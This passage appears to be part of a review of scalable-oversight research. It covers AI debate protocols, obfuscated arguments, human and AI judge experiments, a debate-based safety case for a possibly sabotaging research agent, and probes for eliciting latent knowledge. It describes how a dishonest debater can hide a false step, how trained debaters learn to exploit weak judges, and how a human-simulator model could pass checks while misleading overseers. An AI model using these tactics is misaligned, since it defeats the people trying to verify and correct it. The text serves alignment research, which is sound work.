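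Barnes and Christiano give a method for constructing such arguments that works even in elementary logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that nobody present can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is false, her first assertion is false. If $A$ is true, her second is false, because $F$ is false. So exactly one of them is false, and Bob can't tell which without settling $A$. She then does the same for each assertion, using new statements. After twenty rounds she has 1,048,576 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

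A more familiar example involves factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody is known to have found its factors. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing a factor. Alice says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could find a factor, and much of the world's encryption would be unsafe.

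Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that a proof about a simple test is easier to check for mistakes than a search for huge factors. The physics problems worried them more, because there they could find no feature that distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about small steps to decide for the honest side. One reader suggested that the debaters argue about whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many problems, and the expert may have no argument for it that a judge could follow.

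Iterated amplification has the same difficulty. A model may split a question into parts that it doesn't know how to answer, and the overseer can't always tell the result from a good answer without working through every part.

These findings undermine the hope that a judge can trust a huge argument after following one path through it. The original theorem showed that debate could reach PSPACE, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class closely related to NP in which the checker is given a written proof of manageable length and may use random numbers. They also thought many important decisions had no justification short or robust enough to verify this way.

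### Writing the whole argument down

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. It is efficient for the judge, as before, and also for the honest debater. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the step is correct, Alice wins.

Suppose a procedure takes $T$ steps, some of which are questions to a human rater. The theorem guarantees that the honest debater can win with slightly more than $T$ steps of work, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays the same as $T$ grows. Bob doesn't have to guess where the mistake is, because he can go through all $T$ steps himself.

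This rule blocks Alice's argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to cover more than $10^{300}$ possible divisors and can't write that many lines. But it also blocks an honest debater whose argument is too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. A debate about the short version could expand only parts of it, which would make obfuscation possible again.

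Bob also has to predict what a human rater would say about each step. During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions, and only the disputed step goes to a human rater. After training, nobody consults a rater, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

Because raters disagree, a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says that three quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters read the study. Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three quarters.

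This version needs an additional assumption, called a Lipschitz condition. If the raters' probabilities change by at most $\delta$ on every question, then the probability of the final answer may change by at most $K\delta$:

$$\big|\,P(\text{yes}) - P'(\text{yes})\,\big| < K\,\delta.$$

If $K$ is small, slight errors in the raters' probabilities can't add up to change the conclusion. In the worst case, $K$ is about as large as $T$, and many errors too small to notice could together reverse the answer. The judge needs a number of ratings proportional to $K^2$, so the method saves work only if $K$ is well below the square root of $T$.

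If these conditions hold, the judge accepts a true answer with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, however clever the liar is. ("True" here means implied by the raters' judgements.) The judge's checking power is then at least 0.2, and a majority vote over about a hundred repetitions would raise it to around 0.96. The theorem establishes that the number of ratings needed to settle a single disputed step doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But with the figures printed in the protocol and $K = 1$, that number is about 20 million, though a tighter analysis might reduce it.

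### Making the critic give odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments too long to write out. Their protocol relieves Bob of the task he can't do, which is to name the faulty step:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
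3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

In every round but the last, Bob's probability for a claim is compared with the probability implied by his new figures for its parts. In the last round, it is compared with a human verdict. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other, in proportion to the size of the error.

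Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

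She would also average zero if she said 90% was too high. To profit, she would have to know where the flaw is, or at least know more about it than Bob does.

Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob still gives the same probabilities. Alice then gains 0.1 every time. The rules therefore distinguish an argument Alice understands from one neither debater can assess, which the judge of an ordinary debate could not do.

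Alice gains little, though. Bob completely rejected a true conclusion but was off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. With a thousand subclaims, he would be off by only a tenth of a point on each, so an honest Alice can have a correct argument of this kind and gain almost nothing from it.

For this reason, the protocol's guarantee to honest provers depends on *stability*. A way of splitting a claim is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If the claim is true only when all ten subclaims are, $\rho$ is 10. The paper's example of a more stable claim is "most studies support the drug" in a case where two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob has to doubt each favourable study with probability of about a quarter, so $\rho$ is about 4 whether there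 are thirty studies or three thousand.

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and her way of splitting the claim is stable, she can guarantee herself a certain reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. Second, for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than hers who keeps her average reward close to what her true answers alone would earn. The second part doesn't require stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol errs towards rejecting the claim. This limits the chance of accepting a false answer, but the chance of accepting a true one may also be low.

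Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With $d$ rounds, developers need on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before they see a useful signal. Six rounds of ten subclaims cover a million small steps. If every step must be right, $\rho^d$ is also a million, so the protocol saves no work over checking every step. If $\rho$ were 4 in each round, $\rho^d$ would be about 4,000.

The theorem has three important qualifications. First, the bound on Bob's size grows very fast with the number of subclaims, and one factor in it rises from 128 for two subclaims to more than ten billion for ten. Second, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob with a procedure that uses the true answers and that, they say, nobody could actually run. So a suitable Bob exists, but experiments have to establish whether training produces him. The researchers recommend several training updates to Bob for each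 one to Alice. Third, the guarantee covers average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular question.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### A single prover and a spot check

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on having two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, which they think may not be realistic. In their protocols, a single AI system tries to convince a verifier, who can put a few questions to a human expert or a database.

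They start from a negative result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who showed that no protocol of this kind works for every computation. If the conclusion depends on all of the expert's answers being right, the verifier has to check every one. This is the same problem as in the million-step argument, except that here there is no opponent.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the expert's answers change. A false result then requires many false answers, and random checks will find one. If the result can withstand errors in 5% of the answers, the number of checks is on the order of twenty, multiplied by a factor for how certain the verifier wants to be. The verifier must also make sure that the AI put the right questions to the expert, so the system commits itself to its list of questions and answers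 early on. (A second set of results replaces robustness with the assumption that the expert's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.)

They consider robustness natural where people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. Where robustness is missing, they suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. That helps with careless slips, but not with a mistake that most people share.

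According to *Debate is efficient with your time*, also from 2026, a judge need inspect only about 20 bits to settle a question with a million bits of input. She needs so few because Bob tells her where to look, and 20 bits are enough to name one place among a million. But the theorem again gives him unlimited computing power to find that place, and the paper lists as an open problem whether so few bits would be enough with realistic debaters.

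The Lipschitz condition, stability and robustness are different mathematical assumptions that each limit how much small errors in an argument's parts can affect its conclusion. If one of them holds, a judge has good reason to rely on a few checks to judge the whole argument. If every step must be right, the available guarantee requires a debater to write out the whole argument and a capable opponent to read it.

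### The person at the last step

Unless the question is purely mathematical, these protocols end with a human judgement, which their theorems treat as the truth. An honest debater therefore loses when most raters share a misconception, such as the one about the skater's weight and the ice. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for raters who vary at random, but left open what happens when raters are reliably wrong about some questions. Robustness helps if such questions are rare, but an AI system that chooses its own argument may choose the steps that people get wrong.

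Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to set out everything that would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

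The second claim depends on human judgement, because debate can reward honesty only if the final judgements favour true statements. The fourth claim covers the dishonesty that "mostly honest" still allows. That claim would be reasonable for research in which colleagues repeat important experiments, but much less reasonable if a single false result could do great harm.

The sketch acknowledges that its argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before relying on it. The paper on prover-estimator debate, which Irving also worked on, says future protocols should reduce systematic errors in human input and the risk that debaters hide information in their choice of subclaims.

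*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism of this kind of safety case. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that work on alignment instead tends to produce a justification after the system has been built. This criticism would apply to a debate-based case if developers did not ask whether their raters shared a misconception until training had already exploited it.

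### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, one way to avoid choosing which step to check is to use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. A small program then checks every inference. The word "sorry" in a Lean file marks a step that the writer has left unproved.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI-generated results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

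An obfuscated argument would fail in the proof checker Lean. Such an argument depends on steps that nobody has time to check, but a computer can check a million of them. It will reject the proof if a single inference is wrong, even if no opponent could have found the error. Ordinary written proofs lack this protection. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

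What remains is whether the formal statement means what the person asked. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction stops there, so $3 - 101$ is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of different primes lie at most 2 apart, a famous unsolved problem, and writes the condition as

$$(q-p)^2 \le 4.$$

This is correct on paper. But in Lean, with $p$ and $q$ as natural numbers, $q = 3$ and $p = 101$ satisfy it, and so does 3 paired with any larger prime. Lean would accept a short proof in which every step was valid, but the famous problem would still be unsolved.

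The debate literature contains a harmless gap between a formal proof and its printed version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their 2023 theorem for probabilistic judgements both on paper and in Lean. The Lean version takes its random numbers from outside, whereas in the printed version the debaters produce them together, and some of the constants differ. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. Both versions assume the Lipschitz condition, so the Lean proof can't establish that a real rater satisfies it.

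Even so, formal proof makes the overseer's task much smaller. She only has to understand the statement and the definitions it uses, while the computer checks the 249 pages. A mathematician who knows how subtraction works in Lean will spot the mistake about primes in a minute.

Nobody has turned the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" into a statement that can be given to Lean. An engineer could write down rules for how the vault's cameras and doors behave and prove from them that no thief can get in. But a proof of any length would only be about the rules, and someone would still have to find out whether the real cameras and doors obey them.

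Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one error can be fatal, and use prover-estimator debate for looser claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. This plan is sensible if questions fall into those two groups, which the authors call an optimistic hope. The claim that ten thousand lines of code contain no security flaw seems to belong partly to both. A formal proof can show, for example, that no input makes the program write outside its own memory. But whether the program reveals a customer's address to the wrong employee depends on who is supposed to see it, which may not be written down anywhere. A single leak of that kind would make the whole claim false, so the looser part of the argument isn't stable either.

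## How well judges do when they can ask but cannot see the evidence

The theorems about debate assume that the final human judgement is correct, but experiments can measure how often real judges are right. In the usual design, a judge gets a question about a short story she hasn't read, with two possible answers, one true and one false. Two debaters who have read the story each defend one answer and may quote short passages from the text. In one example, the judge must decide whether an alien ship is mainly concerned with delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters or with delivering them to bounty hunters.

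The judge understands that question as well as someone who has read the story, but she doesn't have the text. The design holds her understanding fixed and varies her access to the evidence. She is like the judge of the sealed coin, except that the debaters can show her parts of the text.

Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers usually use only the hard ones, which most people get wrong when they have 45 seconds with the text but careful readers get right. The judge chooses between one true and one false answer, so an accuracy of 50% means a checking power of 0, and 75% means 0.5.

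### Extracts helped and arguments didn't

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for true and false answers to questions about stories and pick one to three supporting extracts. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. In some rounds they had only the story, in others they also had the extracts, and in others they had both the extracts and the arguments.

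The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not help. The extracts were genuine, and workers could click on one to see it highlighted in the story.

The writers had worked separately, so neither had responded to the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each decision. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

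The judges in both experiments could search the story themselves, so the experiments tested whether debate beats a hurried search. They did not test whether debate helps someone who can't see the story at all.

### An opponent who has read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the system highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

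They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who must defend the true answer half the time and the false answer otherwise. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly significant difference ($p = 0.04$). Before the debates began, the judges had nearly always put the chance of each answer close to 50%, so nearly all of their checking power of 0.68 came from the debates. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

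Quotation alone can't explain debate's advantage, because the advisers quoted more per round than the debaters did. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Verified quotation stops a dishonest adviser from inventing evidence, but not from leaving it out. Debate makes omission harder because an informed opponent can quote the missing passage.

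When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. They did better when the GPT-4 adviser defended a false answer (87%) than when it defended a true one (74%), apparently because it lied badly. Their accuracy against GPT-4 was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy against a practised liar.

### More persuasive debaters

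In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. In the final test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, some after debates and some after consultancies. AI models also served as judges.

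| Experiment | Judge alone, without the story | Single adviser | Debate | Checking power with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% | 0.68 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 0.52 |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of questions, so their gain is approximate. AI judges that could read the whole story were right 92.5% of the time.

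Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different skill. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent. With a single adviser, extra persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. The debate result is encouraging, since an overseer must be able to check answers that were chosen to persuade her. But picking the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a model to be persuasive than training it on thousands of verdicts would. The debaters had also been trained to be helpful and honest, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

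Human judges who could question the debaters were no better at telling which answer was true than judges who only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is most unsure about.

### When nobody verifies the quotations

In this experiment, a program checked whether the quoted words appeared in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled each quotation verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only the verified quotations, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

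Khan and colleagues then tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, using an AI judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, so the arguments helped the liar more than the honest debater. The researchers kept the arguments because people find a debate easier to read with them. Of the human judges who responded to a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. In the 2022 experiments, too, extracts helped and arguments didn't.

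Khan and colleagues explain that without verified evidence, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which his answer was correct, and a judge who couldn't see the real story would have no way to find out. They expect useful debates to rest on something that can be verified, such as trusted sources, experimental data or a simulator.

A verified quotation can still mislead, because the character speaking may be lying or may take the words back on the next page. The verification program can't detect this, so the other debater has to. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen evidence poorly. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to show by quotation, for example because a reader had to infer it from the story as a whole.

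### Taking away the hidden text

If a debater's advantage is a document the judge can't see, passing on parts of it will help the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested what happens when the debater's advantage is ability instead. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, debated, and four models of different strength judged.

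In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program verified their quotations. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge and the debaters saw the same material. These six had no source to quote, so no program verified what the debaters wrote.

On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest. On text tasks with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone ($p = 0.037$), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference ($p = 0.1$). The weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, both did worse with debate. On image questions, debate made no significant difference.

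Khan and colleagues had found the same problem: when Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on exam questions, with nothing hidden from it, it did no better than it did alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI ratings, also concludes from the 2022 to 2024 studies that judges gain little when the debaters know nothing the judges don't, and that extra rounds add nothing.

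Even the gains with a hidden text depend on the baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge who answers alone is an easy baseline to beat, because she sees less information than a judge who reads a debate full of quotations. A judge who reads the whole article is a harder baseline. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every judge, even a weak model, did best when given the whole article rather than a debate about it.

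Kenton and colleagues studied 12 logic-task debates that their strongest judge got wrong, and blamed 11 of them on logical errors by the judge. Often the judge had the question, the evidence and the honest debater's correct account of the flaw in the other's argument, and still chose the wrong side. An experiment that only hides a text from a capable reader would miss this kind of failure.

Kenton and colleagues also tried *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes. Judges were equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84% and had a checking power of 0. When an opponent defended the other answer, judges were slightly worse at accepting correct choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. An overseer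 who looked only at overall accuracy could miss that benefit.

People can sometimes catch a single adviser's mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. To beat the assistant, they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. But these were ordinary mistakes, which are easier to catch than answers selected to fool the reader.

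### Debate and critique in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments varied the judge's strength more systematically. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges did better in debate as their general ability rose, while the debaters' performance hardly changed with their own ability. This suggests that a model specialised in oversight could stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that the 2025 study also found every protocol it tested became less successful as the system under oversight grew stronger.

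The 2026 paper on weak judges tested a setup closer to real training, in which a judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, reads a critic's case, and decides whether the answer deserves a reward. The paper compared this judge with one who hears from a single adviser or sees only the answer. As the title states, debate helped weak judges. No document is hidden from the judge, so the results bear more directly on differences in ability.

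*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also from 2026, went further by training the models on the judge's verdicts. One model proposed a solution and another criticised it, and in some runs the first could reply. The reply brought no advantage in preliminary tests with the usual judge, but it helped when the judge was too weak to solve the problems by itself. The model trained with the weak judge and a reply became nearly as accurate as one trained with the usual judge and no reply.

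The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also weakened as training went on. It fell at about the same rate for the weak judge with the reply as for the stronger judge without it, though the weak judge started lower. The third turn improved the weak judge's verdicts but didn't stop the models from learning to exploit that judge. Training against a judge is a more serious test than choosing among drafts, because the models keep adapting to the judge.

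*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two further results. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without a hidden text helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on a weaker judge's verdicts, which improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

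Carro and colleagues tested people without using a hidden text. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. The whole study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges.

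| Judge | Before | After | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The gain for people supports debate, because nothing was hidden and the single adviser didn't help. But they started below chance, so they would have improved to 50% if they had merely stopped trusting their first impressions and guessed. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is a checking power of only about 0.15. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92. If that was the sample, tossing a coin would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The study is stronger evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes than that it made them reliable.

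A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges didn't improve significantly, even with more members. In panels of similar models, outnumbered members gave up correct answers more often than they switched from wrong answers to correct ones. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

By October 2026, there was strong evidence that debate helps judges when they cannot read the text being debated and a program verifies quotations from it. When judges could see everything, the results depended on who the judge was, and the gains were usually small.

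### From a hidden story to a fact nobody can look up

The experimenters always had an answer key. They used it to mark the judges' answers, to help choose questions on which careful readers agreed, and to assign the true answer to one debater, so the judge could rely on somebody defending it. Michael and colleagues also told judges the right answer after each debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. An overseer asking about a superhuman fact would have no answer key. Both answers offered to her might be false, and a trick that fooled her once would keep working because nobody could tell her that she had been fooled.

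The judges could also have checked the answer by reading the story, and they could understand a quotation from it straight away. An overseer who can't read code lacks this advantage when she wants to know whether ten thousand lines of it contain a security flaw. The system can show her line 4,312, and a program can verify that the line is genuine, but she still doesn't know what it does.

The researchers reply that a text hidden from the judge stands in for superior ability. Michael and colleagues note that language models draw on far more text than any person could read, so part of their advantage over an overseer is information. The stories were also much too long to fit in a debate, as the evidence on a hard scientific question would be. Khan and colleagues add that when their AI judge could see everything, it could ignore the debaters and answer from its own knowledge, so hiding the story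 forced it to depend on them.

This is a fair defence of the design, and both teams acknowledge that hidden information is only one way a model may surpass its overseer. The experiments apply well to questions such as whether any of a company's million emails mentions a bribe, where the overseer would recognise the crucial email if shown it. They apply less well to a long calculation or an unfamiliar kind of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that the same judges gained clearly from debate when information was hidden from them, but barely or not at all when the gap was in reasoning, which counts against using results from one setting as a measure of the other. They suspect, though, that training had prepared their judges to answer questions directly rather than to assess debates, which could have hidden some of debate's value.

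A study could separate the two by varying both what judges can see and what they can understand:

| | Judge sees only what the debaters quote | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can understand the evidence | The story experiments | Little need for debate |
| Judge can't understand the evidence | Closest to a superhuman fact | A test of ability alone |

Kenton and colleagues made a start by using a set of very hard science questions twice, once with nothing hidden and once with a text that only the debaters could read. But the text was an expert's explanation of the right answer, so the honest debater could simply quote it, whereas real evidence seldom includes a written conclusion.

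The code question would make a better test. Researchers could recruit programmers and people who can't program, and ask both groups whether certain programs contain a serious flaw. Some judges would see the whole program and others only the lines that the debaters quoted. In each group, some would decide alone and others after a debate. If debate helped only the programmers who couldn't see the whole program, it would be working by giving them information. If it also helped non-programmers who could see the whole program, it would be making up for a lack of ability.

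The debaters would first need training against both groups of judges, and the results would have to show separately how often judges accepted true answers and false ones. The researchers could also use programs whose flaws nobody had yet found, record the verdicts, and wait for security researchers to find some of the flaws. The correct answers then could not influence the choice of questions or the debaters' instructions, although a program might still have a flaw that nobody ever found.

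## Whether honesty on checkable questions carries over to the rest

If an accountant has made no mistakes in the tax returns his client can follow, she will probably trust him with one she can't. An overseer could treat an AI system the same way. She checks the answers she can, and if they are always right, she believes the others too. This assumes that the system's honesty carries over from the questions she can check to the ones she can't.

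The best reason to think honesty on checkable questions carries over to the rest is that honesty may be the simpler rule for training to produce. A model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict text or camera footage well. If something inside it already tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, then "report that" is a short rule that covers every question, checkable or not. The rival rule, "say what a person would believe", also requires a working picture of how people reason.

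In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues considered a similar argument about effort. A human simulator answers as a person would given what she can see, so it has to work out what she would conclude from the footage. A direct translator answers from what the predictor itself represents as true, so it can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. A penalty on computation might therefore favour honest answers. But if a person needs little reasoning to answer the training questions, imitating her will still take little computation as the predictor grows, while translation may take more. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of training questions might get round this, but left it open.

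### What 3,000 correct answers establish

Suppose an overseer picks 3,000 answers at random from those she can check and finds no errors. If the system's error rate on such questions is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.001.$$

A rate above about 0.1% would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so she can put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. (A quick approximation is three divided by the number of answers checked.)

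This holds only for questions drawn the way she drew her sample, and a question she can't check had no chance of being in it. If such questions make up a share $u$ of the total, then

$$\text{overall error rate} = (1-u)\,e_{\text{checkable}} + u\,e_{\text{uncheckable}},$$

and her sample limits only the first term. With $u$ at 10%, the figures are:

| Answers checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate on checkable questions | Highest possible overall rate, given that limit |
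|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

An overseer can't rule out a human simulator by checking harder and harder questions and extending the trend. That would work if errors became gradually more common with difficulty, but a human simulator makes none as long as people judge correctly. It starts making them where people go wrong and checking fails, so the trend would look perfect up to that point.

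Any confidence about the other 10% therefore has to come from evidence about how the system arrives at its answers. Researchers look for this evidence by choosing questions whose answers they know and hiding some or all of those answers from the method they are testing. As Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, researchers can't use questions nobody can answer, because they would have no known answers to check the results against. A success means less if a human simulator would have succeeded too.

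### Looking for truth without labels

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to tell from these numbers whether a text is true, without using any correct answers to train their method. They wrote out each yes-no question with both answers ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No") and removed from the activations the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". Then they trained a *probe*, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

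If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two versions, the training penalty is

$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2.$$

The first part of the penalty is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to one, as they should. The second discourages probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a penalty of 0.0025, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. Swapping the two numbers to 0.05 and 0.95 leaves the penalty at 0.0025, so training can find a line between true and false statements but can't determine which side is true. Burns and colleagues used the right answers after training to decide this, though they describe a way to do it without them in principle.

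The study tested its probes on six models and ten datasets. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the data, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prompt full of correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar kind of prompt. This weakens the evidence that the model's knowledge survived a push towards falsehood.

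The right answers came from existing labels, such as whether a film review was favourable. Most readers can judge that correctly, so a human simulator would also have done well. The results therefore don't show whether the probe found what is true or what a reader would think.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalty isn't specific to truth. For any way of sorting questions into two groups, there is a probe that tracks the grouping and has a penalty of exactly zero. If the questions are sorted by whether they contain an even number of words, for example, that probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" on the even questions, and the reverse on the odd ones. The theorem doesn't show whether training would ever find such a probe, so they ran experiments.

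Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have registered whether the word she used matched the last word of the prompt. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the probes of the kind Burns and colleagues designed then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. Two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

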